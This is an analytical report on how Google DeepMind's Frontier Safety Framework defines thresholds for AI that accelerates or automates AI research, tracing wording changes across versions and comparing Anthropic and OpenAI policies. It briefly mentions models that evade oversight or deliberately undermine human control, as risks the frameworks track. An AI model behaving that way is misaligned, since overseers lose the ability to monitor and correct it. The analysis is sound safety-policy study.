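# Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI that speeds up or automates AI research, 2024 to 2026

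## The Frontier Safety Framework and its two AI research thresholds

The Frontier Safety Framework (the Framework) is the published policy of Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, on severe risks from its most capable AI models. In the Framework, the company names abilities that would make a model dangerous without extra protection, commits to testing for them, and describes what it would do if a model came close to one. Most of these abilities would help someone do obvious harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid's computers. Two of them concern AI research. Roughly, a model reaches the lower threshold when it substantially speeds up AI progress, and the higher one when it can do all of AI researchers' work.

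Google published version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. It refers to similar policies that two rival developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, already had. Under this general approach, known as "responsible capability scaling", a developer decides in advance which abilities call for stronger safeguards and plans those safeguards before the abilities arrive. Lewis Ho, Rohin Shah and six colleagues developed the text under senior figures including Demis Hassabis, the head of the laboratory, and Shane Legg, one of its founders. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, contributed expertise. For version 2.0 (2025), a team of five, again including Ho and Shah, took input from a wider group that included METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't name their authors. Outsiders have advised,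 but Google drafts the thresholds, tests its own models against them and decides whether a model has crossed one. Google can also change the thresholds, and in every version it has told readers to expect changes.

### From a path to harm to a threshold

To set a critical capability level, Google's staff identify the main ways a model could cause a particular harm, then work out the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) formally defines a critical capability level as a level of ability at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm".

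One of the biological thresholds in version 1.0 is a simple example of the method. Google DeepMind reasoned that many known biological threats are beyond non-experts because they do not know how to obtain or misuse them, and that a model that supplied this knowledge would remove the obstacle. It therefore set the threshold at a model that can significantly enable a non-expert to develop a known biological threat. The threshold does not require the model to invent anything or act on its own, because this route to harm requires neither.

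The word "may" in the definition is important because a model at a critical capability level has only what a harmful path requires of the model itself. The path also needs people, materials, money or bad luck. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it had chosen the levels conservatively and that it was unclear how far they would translate into harm in the real world. Reaching a level is a reason to add protection, even though harm may not follow.

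Google uses early warning evaluations, tests designed around the particular threat behind each level, to find out how close a model is to that level. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that the aim was to run these tests often enough to have notice before a model reaches a level. Models keep improving between tests, so Google sets a trigger somewhat below each level. It has called this trigger an alert threshold since version 2.0 of the framework.

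Version 1.0 specified the safety margin in numbers. Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in "effective compute" and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main training. It intended the tests to flag a model before it came within either margin of a level.

Effective compute combines, on one scale, the computation used to train a model and the gains from better methods, which let the same computation produce a better model. Those gains are called algorithmic progress, an idea that returns in the research thresholds. If a developer trains a new model with three times the computation of the last one, using a method that makes each unit of computation go twice as far, the new model has six times the effective compute. Google DeepMind defined the measure a little more broadly, as one that uses scaling laws (observed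 regularities in how performance rises with size, data and computation) to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. By the company's rough estimate, a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. That is about the square root of six, as expected if model and dataset grow in step and the computation rises with the product of the two.

Google dropped the fixed testing interval after version 1.0. In version 2.0 it said only that it intended to test its most powerful models regularly. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1 it assesses a new frontier model for its first external release, and later versions if their abilities have grown materially. It publishes results for its leading models in separate documents, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

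When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff assess how close it is to the level itself and draw up a response plan. The plan usually draws on two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Deployment measures, such as monitoring and safety training, limit what users can do with a dangerous ability, or what the model can do with it without being asked. An alert does not always lead to new safeguards. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind allows that the model may still be far from the level and its risks acceptable, in which case the plan may just be to move the alert threshold.

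Google DeepMind also uses this logic to clear models, where more depends on it. Under version 3.1, a model that reaches no threshold counts as acceptable for further development and release, because it should lack the abilities that the harmful paths require. That inference depends on how complete the list of paths is and how good the tests are. A path to harm that nobody has thought of has no threshold, so a model capable of it could still be cleared. Google says it keeps looking for further areas of risk, and it has added some. For example, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has a threshold for manipulating people's beliefs, which version 1.0 lacked.

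Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier, the tracked capability level, for risks of significant but not severe harm. Google has defined two of these levels. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers a model's ability to understand its own situation and evade basic oversight. The second is in the same section as the research thresholds but does not measure research skill, so there is no tracked level for a model that speeds up AI research moderately.

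### Why research ability has thresholds at all

Machine learning research and development (ML R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable. It includes designing new models and training methods, writing code, running experiments and using the results to decide what to try next. The glossary in version 3.1 has an entry for the risks of ML R&D but not for the activity itself. The framework comes closest to describing the activity in the higher threshold, which refers to researchers "focused on improving AI capabilities".

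The case for a threshold on AI research ability rests on what the research could lead to, since doing it injures nobody directly. Dragan and colleagues worried that a model good at this work would help spread other models with dangerous abilities, or that it would set off a "rapid and unmanageable escalation of AI capabilities". For example, a thief who stole such a model and had enough computers to run it could use it to help build another model that is good at designing weapons. The escalation could happen without any theft. Safety measures, laws and institutions take time to catch up with each generation of AI, and Google DeepMind wrote in version 3.0 that research ability, badly managed, could reduce "society's overall ability to manage AI risks". By then the company also saw the subject as more than a problem of misuse. Faster research could also weaken the Framework itself. Every alert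 threshold depends on a model not going from safe to dangerous between two rounds of tests, and faster research shortens the time in which Google could notice the change. A threshold on research ability therefore helps to protect all the other thresholds. The argument has more steps than the one about biological weapons, since someone must still use the faster research to build something harmful, or fail to control what it produces. Google has put no probability on any of these steps.

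### The two levels in four versions

ML R&D is the only risk area that has had two critical capability levels in every version of the Framework. They are two of the five critical levels that remain in version 3.1. Google has changed their official names twice, so this report uses *acceleration level* for the lower threshold and *automation level* for the higher one across all four versions.

| Version and date | Acceleration level: official name and gist | Automation level: official name and gist | Part of the document |
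|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 17 May 2024 | "Machine Learning R&D level 1": could significantly speed up research at a leading lab, e.g. algorithmic progress at "3X" the pace | "Machine Learning R&D level 2": could automate the whole AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs | "Critical Capability Levels", in a single table with all other risks |
| 2.0, 4 February 2025 | "Machine Learning R&D uplift level 1": can speed up AI development, or already has, so that progress substantially accelerates, e.g. "2x", from 2020–2024 rates | "Machine Learning R&D autonomy level 1": can automate the whole pipeline at a cost competitive with humans who use AI tools | "Misuse", beside weapons and cyberattacks |
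| 3.0, 22 September 2025 | "ML R&D acceleration level 1": has already sped up AI development, so that progress substantially accelerates from historical rates; no number | "ML R&D automation level 1": can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Section 3, "Machine Learning R&D" |
| 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Same name and wording as 3.0 | Same name and wording as 3.0 | Section 3, now "Machine Learning R&D and Misalignment" |

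The "2x" figure that people often quote as Google's threshold appears only in version 2.0, which Google replaced in September 2025. Version 2.0 gave it as an example and applied it to AI progress as a whole. Version 1.0 also gave an example, "3X", but applied it to the pace of algorithmic progress. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 give no number for either level.

Version 3.1 leaves both definitions exactly as they stood in 3.0. In the change log Google DeepMind lists six changes, and none is to the wording of either level:

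- the new tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- the merger of misalignment (the risk of models that work against their operators' control) with ML R&D;
- stricter recommended security for the thresholds on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation;
- more detail on risk management;
- an account of internal governance;
- a glossary.

Google announced the revision in a short addition to an older post, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The addition covers only the tracked levels and the fuller description of risk management. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, treats the tracked levels and the stricter security for misuse as the two main changes. The merger placed the research thresholds alongside others under a new section title, but a model that fell short of either definition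 in September 2025 would still fall short of it.

Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* on 23 September 2026 that version 3.1 was still the newest on Google DeepMind's site. The company's frontier safety page lists the same four versions as the table. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, keeps both critical and tracked capability levels but places ML R&D under "Loss of Control", a heading that none of the four versions uses.

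## The acceleration level: from "3X" to "2x" to no number

Google has rewritten the acceleration level twice, changing more than the number. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind set the level at a model that "could significantly accelerate AI research at a cutting-edge lab if deployed widely". A comparable boost to other research groups would also have counted. In version 2.0, the level became a model that "can or has been used to accelerate AI development". Since version 3.0, the level has covered only models that somebody has already used this way. The wordings differ on four points.

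| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speeds up | AI research at a leading lab, with algorithmic progress as the example | AI progress | AI progress |
| Example of how much | "3X" | "2x" | None |
| Compared with what | Not stated | 2020–2024 rates | "Historical rates" |
| Ability or actual use | It "could" accelerate research | It "can or has been used" to | It "has been used" to |

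Both numbers came after an "e.g.", so Google never committed to a cut-off. The examples still limited its discretion. Under version 2.0, Google could have called a 1.7-fold acceleration substantial or not, but it could hardly have denied that a twofold one was. Version 3.0 removed that limit by giving no number.

### What the numbers multiply

The example in version 1.0 measured only algorithmic progress, meaning better methods. Since version 2.0, the term has been "AI progress", which also includes computation. AI researchers, human or artificial, contribute mostly through better methods, and an AI that triples the pace of that work does not triple the supply of chips. The same help with research therefore produces a smaller multiple of AI progress than of algorithmic progress, so the drop from 3 to 2 does not necessarily mean that Google lowered the threshold.

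To compare the two examples using round numbers, suppose that the computation behind leading models grows 4x a year and that better methods make each unit of computation 3x as effective as the year before. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12x a year. Google has not defined "AI progress", but growth in effective compute is one reasonable reading, and this illustration uses it.

Algorithmic gains compound, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress fits three years of gains into one, for a yearly gain of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27x. With computation still growing 4x a year, effective compute grows 108x a year. That much growth would have taken about 1.9 years at the old rate, so overall progress is about 1.9 times as fast.

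Doubling overall progress means fitting two years' progress into one, which is 12 × 12 = 144x a year. If computation still supplies only 4x, better algorithms have to supply the other 36x. A 36x gain would have taken about 3.3 years at the old rate of 3x a year, so algorithmic progress has to be about 3.3 times as fast. On these assumptions, the "2x" in version 2.0 is a slightly higher bar than the "3X" in version 1.0.

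| Illustration (invented rates) | Computation, per year | Methods, per year | Effective compute, per year | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4x | 3x | 12x | 1 |
| "3X": algorithmic pace triples | 4x | 27x | 108x | about 1.9 |
| "2x": overall pace doubles | 4x | 36x | 144x | 2 |
| "2x" misread: yearly factor doubles | 4x | 6x | 24x | about 1.3 |

"2x" most naturally means a doubling of pace, since the wording is about progress "accelerating" from earlier "rates". A doubling of pace is the same whether one measures by the month or by the year. It is easy to misread "2x" as a doubling of the yearly growth factor, so that effective compute growing 12x a year would grow 24x a year instead. But at the old rate effective compute would grow 24x in a little over 15 months, so this is a speed-up of less than a third. The misreading also gives a different threshold for every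 unit of time. Doubling the monthly growth factor instead of the yearly one would make effective compute grow about 49,000x a year.

Whether "2x" is the higher bar depends on how much of the progress comes from methods. On a logarithmic scale, where compounding gains add up, methods supply log 3 ÷ log 12, or 44%, of the progress in the illustration. If methods supply a share *s* of progress, and AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by *m* while computation grows as before, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 1 + *s*(*m* − 1). The two examples coincide when *s* is one half, and "2x" is the easier bar to reach when *s* is larger. For instance, if methods improved 6x a year and computation still grew 4x, tripling the algorithmic pace would speed up overall progress 2.1 times, and doubling the overall pace would take only 2.8 times the old algorithmic pace. If methods improved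 2x a year, those figures would be 1.7 and 4.

Growth in computation may not stay on trend either. If it slowed from 4x to 2x a year just as AI tripled the algorithmic pace, effective compute would grow 54x a year, an overall speed-up of about 1.6. The model responsible would match the example in version 1.0 but fall well short of the one in version 2.0. A company could also get a speed-up of about 1.6 without any help from AI, by buying enough chips to raise the growth of its computation from 4x to 16x a year. The definitions from version 2.0 onwards exclude that case because they require the acceleration to result from use of the model. Applying them therefore means separating the model's contribution from that of the extra chips, and Google DeepMind has not written down a method for doing this.

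When the pace of AI progress doubles, the yearly factor of improvement can more than triple, as METR's measurements of "time horizons" show. A time horizon is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes about half the time. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3x a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of newer data, puts the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months, or nearly 11x a year. As the analysis acknowledges, this finding is limited because METR's tasks cover only coding, where laboratories have concentrated their effort. Time horizons also combine the effects of computation and methods. They can show that AI progress has doubled in pace, but they do not show how much of that progress comes from methods, or therefore whether "3X" or "2x" is the stricter example.

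### Faster than what?

Version 1.0 gives no baseline for its "3X". The natural reading compares a laboratory that has the model with the same laboratory without it. Versions 2.0 and later instead compare progress with the past, which can give a very different result. Suppose that research is getting harder, so that without AI the pace of progress would have fallen by half this year, and that AI doubles it back to where it was. The laboratory would depend heavily on AI, progressing twice as fast as it would without the model, but it would show no acceleration from historical rates.

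The dates in version 2.0 have the advantage of being fixed, but progress in those years was not steady. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, looked for acceleration on four measures of model capability. On three of them, two separate trend lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, an index built from a benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI cautioned that other curves also fit the individual measures well, so its data do not establish a growth rate. It also noted that several things changed within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer. Developers could make all of those changes without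 AI doing their research.

*METR Time Horizons* reports a similar change on a composite index, with progress roughly doubling in speed in early 2024, within version 2.0's window. As a simplified example, if progress ran at 1 unit a year from 2020 to 2023 and 2 units in 2024, the five-year average would be 1.2 units a year. A developer that only kept up its 2024 pace would then be going about 1.7 times as fast as the baseline, two thirds of the way from the baseline rate to "2x", even if AI had contributed nothing to its research.

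"Historical rates", the phrase used since version 3.0, has the opposite problem: it gives no dates, so the baseline can rise along with the pace of progress it is supposed to measure. In the invented figures below, progress runs at a steady 100 units a year through 2024, then speeds up by a quarter every year. One column compares each year with version 2.0's fixed window, and the other compares it with the average of the previous three years.

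| Year | Pace (invented) | Against 2020–2024 | Against the previous three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2025 | 125 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2026 | 156 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| 2027 | 195 | 1.95 | 1.54 |
| 2028 | 244 | 2.44 | 1.54 |
| 2029 | 305 | 3.05 | 1.54 |

Measured against the fixed window, the pace of progress nearly doubles by 2027 and triples by 2029. With the moving window, the ratio stays at 1.54, however fast progress becomes, as long as the pace keeps rising by the same proportion. A sudden leap would still raise the ratio, but there may never be one if each new model helps its makers a little more than the last one did.

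Google has not said that it uses a moving window, and "historical" could equally mean the years before AI did any serious research. The glossary added in version 3.1 defines alert thresholds, safety cases and several kinds of deployment, but not "historical rates" or "substantially". The company can therefore choose a baseline after seeing the data.

### From a forecast to a finding

The change from "could" to "has been used" got much less attention than the numbers, and it may matter more. In version 1.0, whether a model reached the acceleration level depended on a forecast of what would happen at a leading laboratory if researchers there used it widely, whether or not they had started. Google DeepMind also interpreted "capabilities" broadly, with a footnote that included anything a model could do after reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning or with "scaffolding", the software that lets a model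 use tools and work through long tasks. A model could therefore have reached the level on the day its training ended.

Under Version 2.0, a model qualified if tests showed it could produce the acceleration, or if it had already done so, even if the tests had missed the ability. Version 3.0 dropped the word "can", so a model that has not yet had the effect no longer qualifies. Leaving aside the number and the baseline, Google narrowed the level, since any model that meets the newer definition would also have met the older one, but not vice versa.

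The remaining test depends on what has happened, so it takes time to apply. A developer might finish training a model in January and give it to its researchers in February. They might use it to find better methods by May, then finish training a successor with those methods in August. Only then can anyone measure how much better the successor is, and one good successor doesn't establish a trend. Under the wording of version 3.0, the first model might not reach the acceleration level until the autumn, even though it had the ability in January. A thief who copied its weights in March would have an equally strong research tool months before the definition applied to it.

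The order of events matters because Google clears a model that reaches no level, inferring that it lacks the dangerous abilities. That inference is at least sensible for the other levels, but it no longer follows for the acceleration level, because a model may be able to speed up AI progress even if nobody has yet used it to do so.

The alert threshold gives Google some protection against the gap, and the company can add safeguards early. New models also tend to resemble their predecessors, so if the last one was speeding up research, staff have good reason to be careful with the next. But this relies heavily on the alert threshold, and to apply it here Google has to predict a future event from present evidence, so it still needs the forecast that it took out of the definition.

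There is still a reasonable case for the change. Tests of research ability use short, well-defined tasks with a score at the end. Real research involves choosing what to work on, waiting for experiments and persuading colleagues to allocate computing power to an idea, so a model may do very well on the tests and hardly speed up a laboratory. Evidence of actual progress reflects all these delays and decisions. In a note in version 3.0, Google DeepMind argued that its own experience is unusually good evidence of acceleration. It doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, whereas it has to assume that an attacker seeking a biological weapon might try harder than its testers to draw out a model's ability. By this argument, if Google's researchers can't get much acceleration from a model, probably nobody can. The company therefore said that it might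 use information about its own progress both to judge whether a model is near the level and to set the alert threshold.

That argument works best for rivals that resemble Google. A developer well behind the frontier might gain much more from a model than Google's researchers do, because the model could supply knowledge that Google's researchers already have. Version 1.0 allowed for this by counting a comparable acceleration of "other AI research groups". The later definitions refer only to AI progress, without specifying whose. If that means progress at the frontier, a stolen model could help a developer that is behind catch up very quickly, even if the model had not reached the level.

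The past-tense wording also makes it hard to say which model has reached the level. Google DeepMind wrote in version 3.0 that it expected acceleration to come more from systems of models built into researchers' workflows than from any model alone. If five successive models each make progress 15% faster than the one before, progress after the fifth runs at about twice its original pace, though no single release made a dramatic difference. A strict reader could hold that no one model caused a substantial acceleration. A more sensible reading credits the fifth model with the whole change, since it is in use when the pace has doubled. The definition allows both readings. Oddly, the automation level is still worded with "can", so a model could in principle reach that higher level on ability alone before anyone had used it enough to reach the acceleration level.

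### What Google has said about the changes

Neither the four versions nor the announcements explain the numbers. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the post that accompanied version 2.0, lists three main updates: recommended security levels, a more consistent procedure for deployment safeguards, and an approach to models that deliberately undermine human control. It also explains why AI research abilities call for especially strong security, but does not mention that the example had changed from "3X" of one quantity to "2x" of another.

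When version 3.0 came out, Flynn and colleagues wrote that Google had "sharpened" its definitions of the critical levels to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. The remark covers all the levels, but it only partly fits the acceleration level. "Has been used" is narrower than "can or has been used" because it covers fewer models, but removing the date and the only figure made the definition less precise. The closest thing to a defence is a general note in the same version, where Google DeepMind wrote that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing and that its assessments would therefore often involve some subjective analysis.

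### The multipliers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Google's two main rivals both kept a number. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold in the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to run twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much to AI research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computation or other inputs. Like the "2x" that Google dropped, this one applies to progress as a whole, but Anthropic defined it more precisely. "Fastest sustained rate" specifies which rate to use from the uneven years before 2025, the reference to AI's contribution keeps the baseline from drifting, and "expects" lets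 the company act on a forecast. Anthropic's threshold is also harder to reach than Google's old one if progress sped up before AI began to help. With the invented figures for 2020 to 2024 used above, twice the fastest rate would be 3.3 times the five-year average.

OpenAI's number is larger and belongs to a more extreme threshold. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), one of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has two levels for AI self-improvement. The "High" level has no multiplier. A model reaches it when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a whole generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the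 first a leading indicator and the second a lagging one, which is close to the "can or has been used" wording that Google dropped. Stating the multiple in calendar time also rules out the 24x mistake. A fivefold speed-up is far beyond Google's old example, though. At the illustrative growth rates above, with computation on trend, it would require algorithmic progress to run about ten times as fast.

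### Whether anyone can check "substantially"

Anthropic's threshold led to a dispute within months, and that dispute is the best available evidence on whether a number helps. In a public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. From figures in the document, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

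METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded that the company had already crossed it.

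Someone who favours a qualitative threshold could cite this episode in support. An interval from 1.3 to 3 doesn't show which side of 2 a company is on, and arguing over 1.97 looks like false precision. The danger depends on whether safety work, laws and institutions can keep up, and they might fail to at 1.5 or cope at 2.5, since nothing changes at exactly 2.

There is also no agreed quantity to measure. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean that they did eight times as much research. Using standard economic models, and assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He presented this as his own opinion,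 and others at METR disagreed with it. Even a correct figure for researchers' output would not measure AI progress, because experiments also need computation. Depending on what it counted, a company could thus report an eightfold, a more than twofold or a roughly twofold acceleration for the same year, and could easily meet or miss a threshold that said only "2x".

These objections to a bare number apply with more force to "substantially", which has the same missing metric and uncertain data and also leaves open how much acceleration is enough. If the evidence is only good to within a factor of two, Google could publish a range, name the measure and the baseline, and say how it would decide a case inside the range. Because Anthropic's threshold included a number, METR could compare its figure of 1.97 with 2 and object to the company's choice of words. If Anthropic's policy had said only "substantially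 faster than historical rates", METR could still have measured the acceleration, but it would have had no grounds for saying that Anthropic was at the threshold.

Even a threshold with a number can't be checked without a clear definition and access to the company's data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. Outsiders know the threshold and METR's verdict, but they can't reconstruct how METR got from one to the other. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about it.

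*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the outside analysis, found that Google's framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability, and that Google could better justify the levels it has chosen. Its sharpest criticism of vagueness is about the tracked level for stealth, but the acceleration level is vague in much the same way. Google has an interest in whether a model is judged to have reached that level, because such a model needs stronger security and a reviewed safety case before Google can release it or put it to high-risk use internally. I would not assume bad faith from that.

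 A company acting in perfectly good faith would still find it easier to conclude that an ill-defined acceleration had not yet become substantial.

The present definition makes it hard to judge how close Google DeepMind is to the level, as two statements from the autumn of 2026 show. In October the laboratory reported that it had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The statements may well be consistent, since AI can be a major factor in progress that has not sped up very much. If the definition included a figure, a measure and a dated baseline, readers could ask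 Google how close that progress was to the level. As it stands, Google could answer "not substantial" without giving a figure.

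## The automation level: from the whole research pipeline to any research team

Whether a model reaches the automation level depends on what work it can do and at what price, regardless of whether AI progress has sped up. This higher threshold therefore avoids the arguments over rates and baselines that surround the acceleration level, but it has other difficulties because Google has changed both the required work and the required price.

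Google DeepMind's version 1.0 set the level at a model that could "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs". Version 2.0 kept the pipeline but required only a "competitive cost", compared with people who use AI tools. Since version 3.0, the level has referred instead to the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities", at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Google did not explain the switch, apart from its general remark about sharper definitions. A model is easier to compare with a team than with a pipeline, because a team has a staff list and a budget.

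### What a research pipeline contains

None of the four versions lists the parts of the pipeline. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how that company's researchers use AI agents, describes one in which researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and put the ideas that work into a main training run. To classify its agents' work, OpenAI borrowed a scheme from Epoch AI with six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them.

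In a hypothetical project, a researcher suspects that a model wastes computation on easy passages of text. She proposes a change to the training method, and a colleague codes it. They train two small models, with and without the change. The changed model does worse, and they take a week to trace the problem to a bug in the code rather than the idea. A larger run then shows a gain on one test and a small loss on another. Someone must decide whether to try the idea at ten times the cost, and later whether to use it in the company's next flagship model, where a mistake could waste months of computing. A model that writes excellent code would help with perhaps half of this work. The rest is diagnosis and judgement, often with little evidence and no score to show whether a decision was right.

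The word "fully" excludes a model that does most of the work and leaves the rest to people. OpenAI was in that position in the summer of 2026. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, but people still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. People intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI called its system an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under direction, and set March 2028 as its goal for an automated researcher.

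The steps left to people can limit the speed of a whole project, even when they are a small share of the work. If AI does 90% of a project instantly and people take as long as before to do the other 10%, the project takes a tenth of the time it used to. Better AI can't shorten it further without taking over some of those remaining steps. A laboratory that worked ten times as fast would very likely be past the acceleration level, but its model would not reach the automation level because it could not do the whole job.

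The word "can" matters here as well, because by Google's wording a model reaches the level if it could manage without people, even if the company still uses them. A company might keep people approving every large training run for safety or out of habit. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the model needed them, because an unnecessary approval looks much like one that prevents a disaster. The company could get some evidence by recording how often people overrule the model and how often they turn out to be right.

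### One team or every team

"Any team" in Google's definition could mean every team or at least one. On its own, the statement that a model can automate the work of any team means that it can do so for all of them. But Google uses the definition as a condition for stronger safeguards, and "if a model can automate the work of any team" could mean that one team is enough. The glossary in version 3.1 has no entry for "team" that might clarify this.

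The difference is large because research teams do very different work. One team might speed up the low-level code used in training. It can test each attempt within minutes using few resources, and a failed attempt does no harm. Another team might decide what goes into the next flagship model. It sees the results of only a few large runs a year, its small experiments often conflict, and it has to persuade other teams to give up computing time. AI will probably be able to do everything the first team does long before it can do the same for the second.

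Suppose Google had 20 teams working on AI capabilities, and a model could do the work of one in 2027, nine in 2028, 19 in 2029 and all 20 in 2030. If replacing one team is enough, a model reaches the automation level in 2027, when the other 19 teams still need their people. If the model must be able to replace every team, it reaches the level in 2030, because in 2029 one team's work is still too difficult to automate.

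Google's reasons for the threshold favour reading "any" as "every team". In version 3.1, Google DeepMind wrote that unrestricted access to such a model could let someone with enough computing power quickly reach abilities "much more powerful" than those in the other critical levels. That is plausible if the model can replace every team. If it could replace only the first team, a thief would get faster training code, which is useful but far from enough to reach such abilities. Google also recommends stronger security for this level than for the acceleration level, which would make little sense if a model could reach it by replacing only the easiest team to automate. The rationale is almost the same as in version 2.0, where it applied to the whole pipeline, so Google seems to have been describing the same danger in new words.

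Two arguments support the other reading, but neither shows that automating one easy team reaches the level. The first is that Google sets each level at the minimum abilities that a path to harm requires, which suggests the lower bar. But that minimum depends on the harm, and automating one easy team does not provide the abilities this harm requires. The second, stronger argument is that a model that can do everything one team does, including making its decisions, has shown an independence that may soon extend to harder teams. That would be a good reason to set the alert threshold at that point, before the level itself is reached.

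Even on the stricter reading, "any team" covers a little less than "the pipeline". A model might be able to replace each team individually while the rest of the company stayed human, but not all of them at once. Someone must divide computing power among the teams and settle their disagreements, and managers outside the research teams may do that work. The phrase "focused on improving AI capabilities" also leaves out safety researchers, and perhaps the people who design chips or run the data centres. A pipeline could reasonably include some of them.

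A threshold based on Google's teams also changes when Google reorganises. When AI takes over a team's work, the company will presumably move the people to something AI can't yet do. Eventually, the remaining teams would be the ones whose work is hardest to automate. Models could then stay below the level for years while taking over more and more of what researchers used to do, just as a moving baseline could hide an acceleration. If automating one team is enough, Google could also reach the level early by giving three people a narrow, easily scored task and calling them a team. It could avoid both problems by listing its teams and their duties on a fixed date and testing later models against that list.

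### How cheap the AI has to be

The level includes a cost test, so it does not apply to a system that can do a team's work only at a hundred times the team's cost. Few organisations could afford to run enough of such a system to change the pace of research. Google has used three versions of the test, and the same system could meet one version and fail another.

A hypothetical team spends $5 million a year on labour and produces one unit of work. With $0.5 million of AI tools, the same people produce two units a year for $5.5 million, or $2.75 million per unit. An AI system working without people produces one unit for $4 million.

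Version 1.0 compares the AI system with human labour, and the system costs 80% as much. In ordinary use, "a fraction" of a cost means much less than 80%, so the system probably fails. Version 2.0 compares it with people who have AI tools. The system's $4 million is 45% more than their $2.75 million, which is hard to call competitive, so it probably fails again. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no sentence about AI tools. If the comparison is with the unaided team, the AI system is cheaper and passes. If it is with the team as it would really work, tools included, the result depends on how large a cost difference still counts as "approximately comparable".

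The comparison in version 2.0 is harder for a model than it looks, because the people it is compared with could be using tools that run on the same model. As long as people contribute more than they cost, people with the model will be cheaper than the model alone. To compete on price, the model therefore has to be good enough that adding people saves little or nothing. It isn't clear whether Google meant to drop this condition in version 3.0, because its researchers use AI and "the work of any team" could still mean work done with AI tools.

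The newer wording also counts "all-inclusive" costs, and AI research needs a great deal of computing as well as labour. With $20 million of computing for experiments added to each budget, the unaided team costs $25 million, the team with tools $25.5 million, and the AI system $24 million.

| What the comparison includes | People, per unit of work | AI system, per unit of work | AI cost relative to people |
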